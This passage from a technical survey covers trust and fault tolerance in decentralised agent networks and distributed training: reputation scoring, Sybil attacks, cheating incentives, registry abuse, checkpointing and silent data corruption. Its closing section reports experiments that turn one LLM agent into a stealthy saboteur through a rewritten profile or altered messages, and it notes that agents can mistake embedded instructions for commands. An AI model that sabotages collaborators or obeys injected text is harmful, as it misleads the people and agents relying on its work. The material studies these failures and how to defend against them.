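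Tomašev and colleagues also propose cancelling an agent's permissions automatically if its reputation suddenly drops. This is fast, but it creates a new way to attack honest agents. Their own list of threats includes clients who falsely report failures to drive a competitor out of the market. If a few false reports can trigger the cancellation, those clients can shut the competitor down at once.

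### Turning a record into a score

The Beta reputation score estimates the chance that a node's next job will go well. For r good outcomes and s bad ones, it is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the same as giving every node one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at the start. A new node scores 0.50, and a node with eight successes and no failures scores 9/10, or 0.90. That score is enough for the $10 translation but not for the one that could cost $990. Reaching 0.99 takes 98 successes without a failure.

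Chard and colleagues built a version of this score into Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Cairn halves the weight of old ratings every three days, because services change. It also moves the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. The final score is a weighted average of the Beta score and 0.5, in which the Beta score has weight n/(n + 3) and n is the total weight of the ratings after halving.

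| Record | Beta score | Cairn's final score |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Eight successes | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| The same eight, three days later | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 98 successes | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In simulations with honest raters and some unreliable agents, the final scores differed from the agents' true success rates by 0.017 on average. The scores remained reliable when some agents rated every peer zero, as long as those agents were a clear minority. When they made up nearly half of all agents, the system wrongly flagged almost every honest agent.

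Detection also depended on how agents used the scores. When they chose partners at random, or in proportion to their scores, the system caught nearly all the agents that always gave wrong answers, with F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.94. When they refused to deal with any agent below a fixed score and confidence level, F1 fell to 0.07, because low-rated agents got no work and so nobody collected the evidence needed to identify the faulty ones. A strict threshold may protect one delegator, but it makes the shared record less reliable if everyone uses it.

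Warnings are also harder to find than praise. Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records by task and checked whether the tool an agent had used came up in the top five results. Tools with mostly bad ratings came up 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. An agent that finds no warning therefore shouldn't conclude that a tool is safe.

### Cheap identities

All these scores assume that a node keeps one identity. A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many nodes, breaks that assumption. John Douceur's 2002 paper describing the attack showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. A network can require every identity to solve a hard puzzle at the same time, but someone with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest node can still pass as 1,000 nodes.

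When new identities are easy to create, a node that cheats can also escape its record by registering again. A node with eight failures and no successes has a Beta score of 0.10, but after registering again it starts at 0.50. To remove this incentive, the network would have to treat newcomers no better than nodes known to cheat, which is hard on honest newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick called this "the social cost of cheap pseudonyms" in 2001.

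EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, reduces the influence of fake raters. Each node divides one unit of trust among the nodes that have served it well. A rating then counts in proportion to the rater's own score, so the network calculates all the scores together, repeating the calculation until they settle. The score of node j is

tⱼ = (1 − a)(c₁ⱼt₁ + … + cₙⱼtₙ) + apⱼ,

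where cᵢⱼ is the share of its trust that node i gives to node j. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for nodes that the designers chose in advance, and pⱼ is node j's share of that reserve.

Suppose A is the only node chosen in advance, and it gives all its trust to B. B gives 90% of its trust to A and 10% to X, which once helped it. X and Y belong to the same attacker and give all their trust to each other. If a, the share of trust returned to A at each step, is zero, X and Y end up with all the trust because they never pass any back to A or B. If a is 0.2, they hold only 15% between them. Adding a thousand more fake nodes would not increase that share, because all their trust ultimately comes from B. To gain more, the attacker has to win over honest nodes. But this protection depends on someone's choice of A.

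### When cheating pays

Even a perfectly accurate reputation won't keep an agent honest if it can earn more by cheating once and starting again. A rational agent cheats when

one-off gain > lost income + forfeited deposit + cost of a new identity.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) turns this comparison into a model of agent markets. An agent with a better and longer record gets more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes part of the money it handles and restarts with almost no reputation.

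In the baseline example, the most business an agent can have in one period is 1. An honest agent earns a fee of 6% of that business, a cheat can take 70%, and re-entering the market costs 0.05. A new identity attracts only 1% as much business as the best one. If income one period later is worth 90% as much as income now, a fee of 0.06 in every period is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.60 in total, while the new identity's future business is worth about 0.005. The table compares this case with one in which the agent must deposit 10% of the business it handles, and tying up that money costs it 3% of the deposit each period.

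| | No deposit | 10% deposit |
|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Lost income | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Forfeited deposit | 0 | 0.100 |
| Cost of a new identity | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Total loss | 0.645 | 0.715 |
| Does cheating pay? | Yes | No |

These figures come from the model's simplest case, in which reputation barely changes from period to period and a restarted agent never recovers. Cheating would pay more if the agent could quickly rebuild its reputation. A more patient agent has less reason to cheat. If it values next period's income at 95% of today's, honest work is worth 1.20 and cheating only about 0.66, so it needs no deposit to stay honest.

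A good reputation can make cheating more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. With the same figures and no deposit, an agent with 30% of the maximum business earns 0.180 by staying honest and 0.165 by cheating. With the maximum business, it earns 0.600 by staying honest and 0.655 by cheating. An agent could therefore behave well while it has little business and steal once clients trust it with enough money. If a new identity cost nothing, cheating would pay at any level of business in this example.

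The deposit works only if the network can detect cheating and prove it. In the example, an agent that cheats must expect to lose the deposit at least 85% of the time, even if it always loses its old identity. In the scheme Tomašev and colleagues describe, the agent pays the deposit into escrow before starting, and the job counts as successful unless the client objects by a deadline and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. This works better for calculations a referee can repeat than for a translation whose quality is a matter of taste.

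Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort that agents who stay honest put into their work, and may reduce it. Tying up money makes extra business less profitable, so these agents have less reason to earn a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

They also find that forcing a cheat to start again generally deters cheating better than letting it continue under its old name with a lower score. The Beta score averages over an agent's whole history, so an agent with 98 successes that then steals from a client drops only from 0.99 to 0.98. Serious misconduct therefore needs a separate penalty.

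### An open registry in practice

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet in use when Xiong, Li and colleagues studied the system for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

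One study collected all 173,473 registrations and every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, along with the files the entries pointed to, the transaction fees and related payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
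| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% gave no address for a registration file. According to the paper's abstract, 3% to 15% of agents had a "live" service, but this only means that a valid registration file listed one, so the share of agents that would have answered a request may be lower.

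The ratings were no more informative. At least 98.7% on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. They also had no common scale, since some reviewers entered scores out of 5, others scores out of 100, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function averages the selected ratings and accepts values as large as 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this attack, but one extra rating of 100 would still raise the typical agent's average to 90.

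Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by grouping reviewers' accounts that had first received money from the same funder. A shared funder suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange might also receive their first coins from the same account. Xiong and colleagues call the groups "candidate" campaigns. The figure for BNB Smart Chain also covers only 76 reviewers.

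The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The flagging method excludes accounts funded by a contract, so it can miss coordination as well as overstate it.

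The standard includes a warning that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. It leaves scoring to outside services that choose which reviewers to count, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-rating systems this would require did not yet exist. They did not show that anyone lost money because of a false rating.

There may have been little to steal. The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated) examined 432,913 payments through one contract on Base that handles payments by software agents. They totaled $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. Many registrations may instead come from people hoping for the free tokens that projects sometimes give to early users.

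The registries kept growing, and by 1 September 2026 Shen and colleagues had counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains and 505,567 ratings from only 21,872 addresses. On one blockchain, a single address had written every rating.

### Repairs and their price

Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry hide agents without a working service, give each type of rating a fixed scale, and replace the average with a median or trimmed mean. These changes take little effort and are worth making, but they would not stop a Sybil attack, because a median also fails once most of the ratings are false.

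Their other proposals make false ratings more expensive. Reviewers would have to show proof of a payment or a completed task, and would either put up a deposit or have their influence depend on how much they had paid. The registry would also limit the combined influence of accounts with the same funder.

Proof of payment is limited evidence, because an owner can pay its own agent from another account and get most of the money back. Shen and colleagues found similar circular payments. On 4 December 2025, at least 42% of the $103,687 handled by the contract they studied was the same money passing from one account to the next. A limit per funder also has weaknesses, because an attacker can obtain coins from several sources, and honest customers of one large exchange might have to share a single limit.

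Shen and colleagues suggest registration deposits and proof of personhood, which checks that a real and distinct person is behind an account. They warn that no single remedy fits every pattern of abuse. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each, so a limit per address would achieve little. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered about 33 agents each, and proving that a real person owns each address would not reduce that number. Shen and colleagues also consider registration fees ineffective on Avalanche, but a fee for every agent would still make registering 33 of them more expensive.

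Many of these repairs bring back the central authorities that open networks are meant to avoid. Someone has to issue the proofs of personhood, choose EigenTrust's initial trusted nodes, and appoint the panels that settle disputes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding reliance on trusted third parties among the core values of the cryptocurrency movement. Networks can soften this conflict by letting several organisations issue credentials and letting each delegator decide which ones to accept. Not every network aims to avoid central authorities. Pluralis already decided who could join its training run, and a company that owns all its machines can issue their certificates itself.

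The repairs also favour incumbents. A large company can afford a deposit more easily than a student with one graphics card, and a newcomer can't earn ratings until someone gives it work. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents that have earned little trust work under strict limits, such as a cap on the value of each transaction. Cairn's simulations suggest that the network also needs to keep giving some work to agents with low scores. But an agent can build a good record on easy, low-risk jobs and then use it to win a job valuable enough to steal from. A good score on small jobs is therefore weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with a large one, so the deposit should grow with the value of the job.

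## Keeping the network running and recovering after failure or attack

Careful admission keeps out some hostile nodes, but honest nodes still fail, and failures are more frequent in larger networks. A cluster's mean time between failures is one chip's mean time between failures divided by the number of chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds.

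Real GPUs last longer than that. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one per GPU every 5.8 years, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). The 18 minutes between failures on Meta's cluster of about 100,000 GPUs works out to one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. Even at that rate, a job using the whole cluster would usually lose a machine within an hour.

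### Checkpoints and how often to save them

The standard remedy is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and everything else the job needs to resume. After a failure, every node loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. Saving more often reduces the work to repeat but takes more time away from training.

Suppose each save pauses training for C minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the job saves every T minutes. Saving then takes up a share C/T of the time. The average failure comes halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 minutes of work, which is a share T/(2M). The total loss is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives

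T = √(2CM).

John Young published this rule in 1974. At the best interval, the job loses a share √(2C/M) of its time, not counting restarts.

| Time between failures | Time to save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 11% |
| 18 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes | 33% |
| 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds | 10% |
| 3.5 minutes | 5 seconds | 46 seconds | 22% |

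A cluster four times as large loses twice as large a share of its time, unless it can save faster. This rule is an approximation that works when a save is short compared with the time between failures. It also assumes that the system detects every failure immediately.

Restarting the job also loses time. Elastic training reduces this loss by dropping the group of chips that failed and continuing with the rest. But all the chips must still stop while the system detects the failure and reorganises the work, which can take tens of seconds. If a chip fails every 26 seconds, these pauses take up a large part of the run.

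### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which a failure stops only part of the cluster. The system divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has its own copy of the model, trains on its own share of the data and never waits for the others. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, combines their work. An earlier method, DiLoCo, also let the copies train separately for a while, but every learner had to finish before the copies could be merged.

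In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments. The syncer merged one fragment per training step, so each fragment's turn came every 24 steps.

After each step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. The syncer waits for a quorum of at least K learners, where K was 1 in most of the experiments. This quorum keeps broken learners from holding up the merge, but unlike the quorums in the agreement protocols, it doesn't protect against learners that send false information.

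After reaching the quorum, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can join. This grace window doesn't delay training, because learners keep training during a merge, and the merge only has to finish within two training steps. If each step takes 5 seconds, and gathering the quorum and merging take 7 seconds together, 3 of the 10 seconds are spare, and the syncer can wait for most of them.

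The syncer then fetches the fragment from each learner that reported and calculates how far it has moved since the last merge. It combines these changes, giving each learner the weight

tokens × (tokens / steps).

A learner's weight is its total number of tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions. A learner that took 24 steps of one million tokens each has a weight of 24 × 1 = 24. One running at half speed would have taken 12 such steps and have a weight of 12 × 1 = 12. One that had lost half its chips might have taken all 24 steps with half as many tokens in each, giving a weight of 12 × 0.5 = 6. The formula gives more weight to tokens processed in large batches.

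Douillard and colleagues found that the learners' changes are nearly perpendicular to one another. A plain average of M such changes is therefore shorter than a typical one by a factor of about √M. For most of the model, the syncer avoids this by averaging the changes' lengths and directions separately. It updates the fragment with the result and sends the new version to the learners, which overwrite their own copies.

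After a short interruption, a learner resumes with slightly outdated parameters and receives newer fragments as usual. After a long one, it requests a copy of the model from another learner. The rest of the cluster keeps training during the transfer, and the recovering learner stores any updates that arrive and applies them afterwards.

### What the simulated failures showed

Douillard and colleagues simulated up to 2.4 million chips, each failing once a year on average. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

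| Learners | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| 1, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

With 1.2 million chips, a job that needs 100 days of useful work would take about 172 days with one elastic learner and 114 days with eight. With eight learners, a failure interrupts only an eighth of the cluster, so the cluster can be about eight times as large at the same goodput. Goodput is 88% both for one elastic learner with 150,000 chips and for eight learners with 1.2 million.

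The failures did little harm to the model. Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using far fewer chips than they simulated and imitating failures by reducing the amount of data per step. With eight learners and failures at the rate for 1.2 million chips, the model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a single learner with no failures.

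The grace window mattered when Douillard and colleagues mixed faster and slower chips in a run with eight learners. Waiting for all eight gave a goodput of 84% and an image score of 37.6. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100% but the image score fell to 25.7, a loss of quality that goodput does not measure. Adding the window kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back to 37.0.

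The simulated chips failed more often than Meta's GPUs do. At Meta's rates, it would take roughly 500,000 to 870,000 GPUs to fail as often as the 150,000 simulated chips, so today's clusters would gain less than the table suggests. The simulation also included only failures in which chips stopped and later came back, not ones in which they produced wrong numbers.

### Giving up identical copies

Douillard and colleagues explain their design through the CAP theorem, a result associated with Eric Brewer about consistency, availability and partition tolerance in systems that share data. When a network failure splits a system, the separated parts can either keep answering requests and risk giving out-of-date answers, or refuse some requests to stay consistent.

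In the training version of the CAP theorem, consistency means every chip works from the same parameters, availability means training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means it continues when connections are slow or broken. Standard training keeps all copies of the parameters identical and stops when something fails, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo lets the copies differ so that training can continue.

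The theorem applies here only by analogy and can't show whether a model will still learn well from copies that differ. The test scores are the evidence for that. A bank could not accept two different balances for the same account, but training can tolerate small differences between copies because later merges reconcile them.

The design makes runs harder to reproduce, because the learners in each merge depend on which ones reported in time. The system therefore records merges, token counts, failures and recoveries on an event tape. Replaying the tape reproduces the model bit for bit. The system still saves checkpoints in the background, in case too much of the system fails at once.

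### Broken learners and lying ones

The weighting formula uses counts that the learners report themselves. If one of eight otherwise equal learners claims ten times as many tokens for the same number of steps, its weight is 100 times that of each other learner, or 93% of the total. Averaging directions separately limits how far a learner that reports its counts honestly can turn the merged change, but it doesn't limit the length, so one enormous change makes the merged change enormous too. With a quorum of one, a merge may contain only a single learner's work.

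Douillard and colleagues describe no defence against a learner that deliberately sends false updates. This is reasonable for a company that owns all its chips, but a defective chip can also send a damaging update. Separating the learners contains crashes but not wrong values, because every learner overwrites its fragments with the merged versions. An error in one learner can therefore reach all the others within about 24 steps. Merging by median could protect against one bad learner only if at least three learners took part in every merge.

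### How often chips give wrong answers

Silent data corruption is much rarer than crashes. Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3's training to it, or one every nine days, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*.

ByteDance has measured it over a longer period. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. That is about one incident every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, in line with Google's estimate for Gemini. The count includes only incidents their detector caught, but after they deployed it, other checks found just one more.

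All the incidents came from permanent defects that caused errors only occasionally. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. The errors also depended on the numbers involved, so a GPU could pass a standard test and then fail on real training data.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared about a year after deployment. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more over time. In the team's experience, synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that standard diagnostic tools missed about 30%. The difference may come from the tools or the GPUs tested, but at either rate, passing a test is weak evidence that a GPU is sound.

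Many training systems raise an alarm when a result is infinite or "not a number". In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU and found that only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number". About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. The share of incidents that trigger an alarm could be higher, because one defect can corrupt thousands of values and an ordinary-looking wrong value can lead to an infinite one later. But most of the incidents at ByteDance didn't trigger these alarms either.

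### Training on machines known to be faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each of these and on a healthy machine, using settings that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the hardware.

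In training from scratch, the loss curves looked the same as on the healthy machine, but the parameters gradually diverged. One machine worked correctly for about 450 steps before its parameters began to drift. In a separate test that reset the parameters after every step, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's length.

Drift can be harmless, because changing the order of the training data also leads to different parameters. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions. Models from most of the faulty machines scored about as well as the model from the healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's answers no more than the answers of a model trained on reshuffled data did.

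In one run, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading-comprehension task, and the finished model scored 0% instead of 90.8%. On two other machines, the loss jumped similarly in the middle of the run, but training recovered and the final models were normal. Another study of faulty hardware, *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

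These experiments don't show how much damage one faulty machine would do in a large cluster. Each model trained entirely on a single machine, so the faulty hardware did all the computation. In a large cluster, averaging would dilute its errors, but the run would last much longer.

### Catching errors during training

Lei and colleagues' detector, AEGIS, checks matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in training. Suppose a GPU multiplies the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The result is (13, 16), whose entries add up to 29. The rows of the matrix add up to 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If the GPU had returned (13, 18), the entries would add up to 31 instead of 29. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

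Training usually stores numbers with only a few digits, so rounding can hide a real error. AEGIS therefore adds up the results inside the GPU, before the final rounding. Where training already calculates something twice to save memory, AEGIS also compares the two results. It repeats suspicious multiplications while the GPU is waiting for other work, and reports an error only after this second check. The whole system slowed training by 0.86%.

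*TrainSDC* focuses on the calculations where errors do the most lasting damage. In the forward pass, these are the queries and keys, the numbers that set how much each token draws on the others. An error there hardly changes the loss at first but can change the course of training. *TrainSDC* calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. At selected points elsewhere in the model, it checks how much a layer enlarges or shrinks its input and compares this with the median of the other workers. After an alarm, it discards and repeats the training step.

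The system protects gradients differently. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before calculating the gradients, then divides them by the same amount before updating the model. Gradients are often tiny, and changing a 0 to a 1 in a gradient's exponent can multiply it by billions. Changing a 1 to a 0 shrinks it, which usually does less harm. The scaling makes more of the vulnerable bits 1s until the division, without changing the update.

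In tests with two small models, the system caught 71% and 63% of the faults injected into the forward pass. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps and slowed training by 1.7% and 6.8%. It caught 41% to 43% of the faults that changed ten numbers and 78% to 86% of those that changed 100,000. The missed faults did little damage, since the final loss stayed within 0.001 of that in a clean run.

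The tests assumed that faults do not recur, and the repeated steps ran without faults. At ByteDance, by contrast, every incident came from a permanent defect. Such defects cause errors only occasionally, so repeating a step on the same GPU would often give the right answer. But the GPU would make more errors later unless someone used the alarms to find it and remove it from the cluster. The tests were also small, using models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters on six GPUs.

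### Isolating the source

Recovering from a hostile node involves detecting it, isolating it, rolling back the model, removing any remaining influence and deciding whether to let the node return. Companies already do much of this for defective GPUs. Hostile nodes are harder to handle because they can adapt to the recovery procedure.

Statistical checks such as SENTINEL's, or repeating calculations, can detect a suspicious node. The network can then isolate the node by refusing its messages and cancelling its credentials, so that it cannot send more updates or give its copy of the model to a recovering node.

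Finding a faulty node can take longer than removing it. Zheng and colleagues describe SDCHunter, a ByteDance system that divides the cluster into two groups and gives both the same data. It then compares hashes of the results passed between pipeline stages. The first mismatch points to a small set of machines, which the operator removes before resuming training. SDCHunter then replays the failed step on those machines and on healthy ones to find the defective GPU. Training resumed within an hour of isolating the faulty stage, and the system had handled 40 incidents.

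The method requires healthy machines to produce results that match bit for bit. ByteDance achieved this with less than 0.01% extra time per step, whereas RepOps added 67% or more. Much of the difference is probably because RepOps has to make different types of GPU produce identical results, while a company can tune the calculation for its own hardware.

A replay may not expose a hostile node, because the node can compute honestly if it recognises the test. Investigators therefore also need the original messages, signed so that the sender can't later deny them.

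### Rolling back after late detection

If the system catches an error before the step ends, it has nothing to roll back. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that repeating the latest step could effectively repair the damage. If a bad update is noticed only later, the usual remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint.

The longer an error goes undetected, the more checkpoints contain it. Zheng and colleagues estimated the consequences for a defective GPU, based on how often its errors are visible in the loss. The last two columns give the extra computing as a share of the full training run.

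| Chance of a visible error per step | Steps before detection | Spoiled checkpoints | Retraining | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | At most 1 | 0.02% | 0.29% |
| 1% | 100 | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.5% | 290% |

The diagnosis figures are for an older method that replays the workload until the fault recurs. In the last row, finding one faulty GPU would take nearly three times as much computing as the training run. Zheng and colleagues call their retraining figures optimistic. The last figure looks especially low, since detection takes ten times as long as in the row above but the retraining estimate is the same.

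Operators also have to keep old checkpoints long enough to recover from problems they discover late. Suppose a job saves every 400 steps and keeps the last five checkpoints. If a node starts sending bad updates and the operator discovers this 3,000 steps later, every saved copy is already contaminated. An attacker can cause this deliberately by making small changes that do not affect the loss. Keeping a few much older copies, such as one per week, limits the damage but takes more storage.

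### Removing a node's influence

Returning to a checkpoint from before a node's first harmful update removes that node's influence completely, but it also discards all the honest work since then. Subtracting the node's updates from the current model can damage the model further, although it appears to waste less work.

Suppose a model has one parameter whose best value is zero, and each honest training step reduces its distance from zero by 10%. A hostile node pushes the parameter from zero to 10. After 20 honest steps, it has returned to about 1.2. Subtracting the original push of 10 would then move it to −8.8, much further from zero, because the honest steps had already corrected most of the damage. Those steps would have been different without the push.

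The operator could instead store every node's updates, then restore a clean checkpoint and reapply only the honest nodes' updates. This shortcut, a form of federated unlearning, takes less computing than retraining, but the result is approximate because the honest nodes calculated their updates from a contaminated model. The recovered model could still contain a backdoor even if its loss is normal.

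Good records make an exact rollback easier. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the event tape records when each learner's work entered the model, so an operator could find the last checkpoint from before a suspect learner joined. Replaying the tape exactly would reapply the bad updates. To remove them, the operator would have to retrain without that learner, and the honest learners would then produce new updates.

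### Letting a node return

Zheng and colleagues found that the wear behind these errors is irreversible, so a defective GPU should rarely return to service. Testing can't easily show that a suspect GPU is healthy. If a defect shows in one test run out of 50, the GPU has a 36% chance of passing 50 runs in a row, and a 95% chance of catching the defect takes about 149 runs. *GUARD* combines offline tests of nodes with monitoring during training, but it mainly targets slow machines rather than wrong results.

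A compromised node needs clean software, new keys and a fix for the weakness that let the attacker in. It could then return on probation. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare copy of the model that repeats one worker's calculation at each step so that the system can compare the two gradients. A returning node could run this copy, which would let the operator check its gradients without using them to update the model. Because a hostile node could wait for probation to end, the operator should still check its work and limit the size of its updates afterwards.

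## How one faulty agent affects a group of language-model agents

Most of the defences described so far, such as the median, compare numbers. Language-model agents exchange text, which cannot be ranked or averaged. If five agents suggest one diagnosis and a sixth suggests another, no formula for spotting outliers can determine whether the sixth is faulty or is the only one that took an unusual symptom into account.

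Text can also do more harm than a false number. A message may combine an error, such as a wrong drug dose, with an argument that persuades agents that had the right dose to change it. It may also contain instructions, which a language model can mistake for commands from its owner because it receives both its commands and the material it reads as one stream of text.

### One saboteur in six systems

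Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, without telling the other agents. They used two methods. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite the agent's profile, the text that describes its role, so that the agent still does its job but introduces errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters its messages before they reach the other agents. By default, it puts errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

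The systems had three kinds of structure. In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from an analyst to a programmer to a tester. In a flat system, the agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchical system, several agents work on the problem and another, such as the judge of a debate, makes the final decision. The tasks were programming, arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two answers was better.

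| Structure | Systems (number of agents) | Faulty agent | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT (5), Self-collaboration (3) | The programmer | 23.7% |
| Flat | Camel (2), SPP (2 to 5) | The agent doing the work | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | MAD (3), AgentVerse (4) | A debater or problem-solver | 5.5% |

The ranking was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both ways of adding errors. The size of the hierarchy's advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchy's drops as 12.1% and 9.2%.

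Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's strength to the agent at the top, which receives several answers to the same sub-task and can reject a bad one. If so, the benefit comes largely from duplicated work, and a chain with two programmers and a tester that compared their code might do about as well. They also never made the top agent faulty in this comparison. In a smaller programming test, sabotaging the agent that gives instructions did more damage than sabotaging the one that follows them. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty worker, and MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer.

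The average drop was largest for programming, at 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for judging answers and 4.7% for translation. A single wrong line can make a whole program fail, whereas a translation with one wrong word scores only slightly lower.

Errors did the most harm when they looked normal, so code that ran but did the wrong thing hurt more than code with broken syntax. In three systems, raising the share of corrupted lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the result, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Sometimes a group did better with a saboteur than without one, because an agent that fixed an obvious planted error also repaired an older bug nearby. But agents in all six systems could be fooled by a false code comment that the bug was already fixed.

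Rewriting one agent's profile reduced the group's performance by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o. The drop was larger with the stronger model, GPT-4o, because it was better at following the instruction to make stealthy errors. The other agents also ran GPT-4o but missed many of these errors.

### Challenging and inspecting messages

Huang and colleagues then tested two remedies. The Challenger adds an instruction to every agent's profile that allows the agent to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads all messages and corrects them before delivery. The table gives the programming scores of Self-collaboration, one of the two systems in this test.

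| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten profile | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With a rewritten profile, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%, the figure in the paper's abstract. With altered messages, they recovered 93%. This is a large gain from a few extra instructions and one extra agent, and the remedies barely reduce accuracy when every agent is honest.

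The Inspector has to be honest because it can rewrite every message. A hostile one would have more power than any other agent in the group, much like a hostile verifier in SENTINEL. The saboteurs in these tests also had no instructions to argue back when another agent questioned their work.

### How the layout affects the spread of an error

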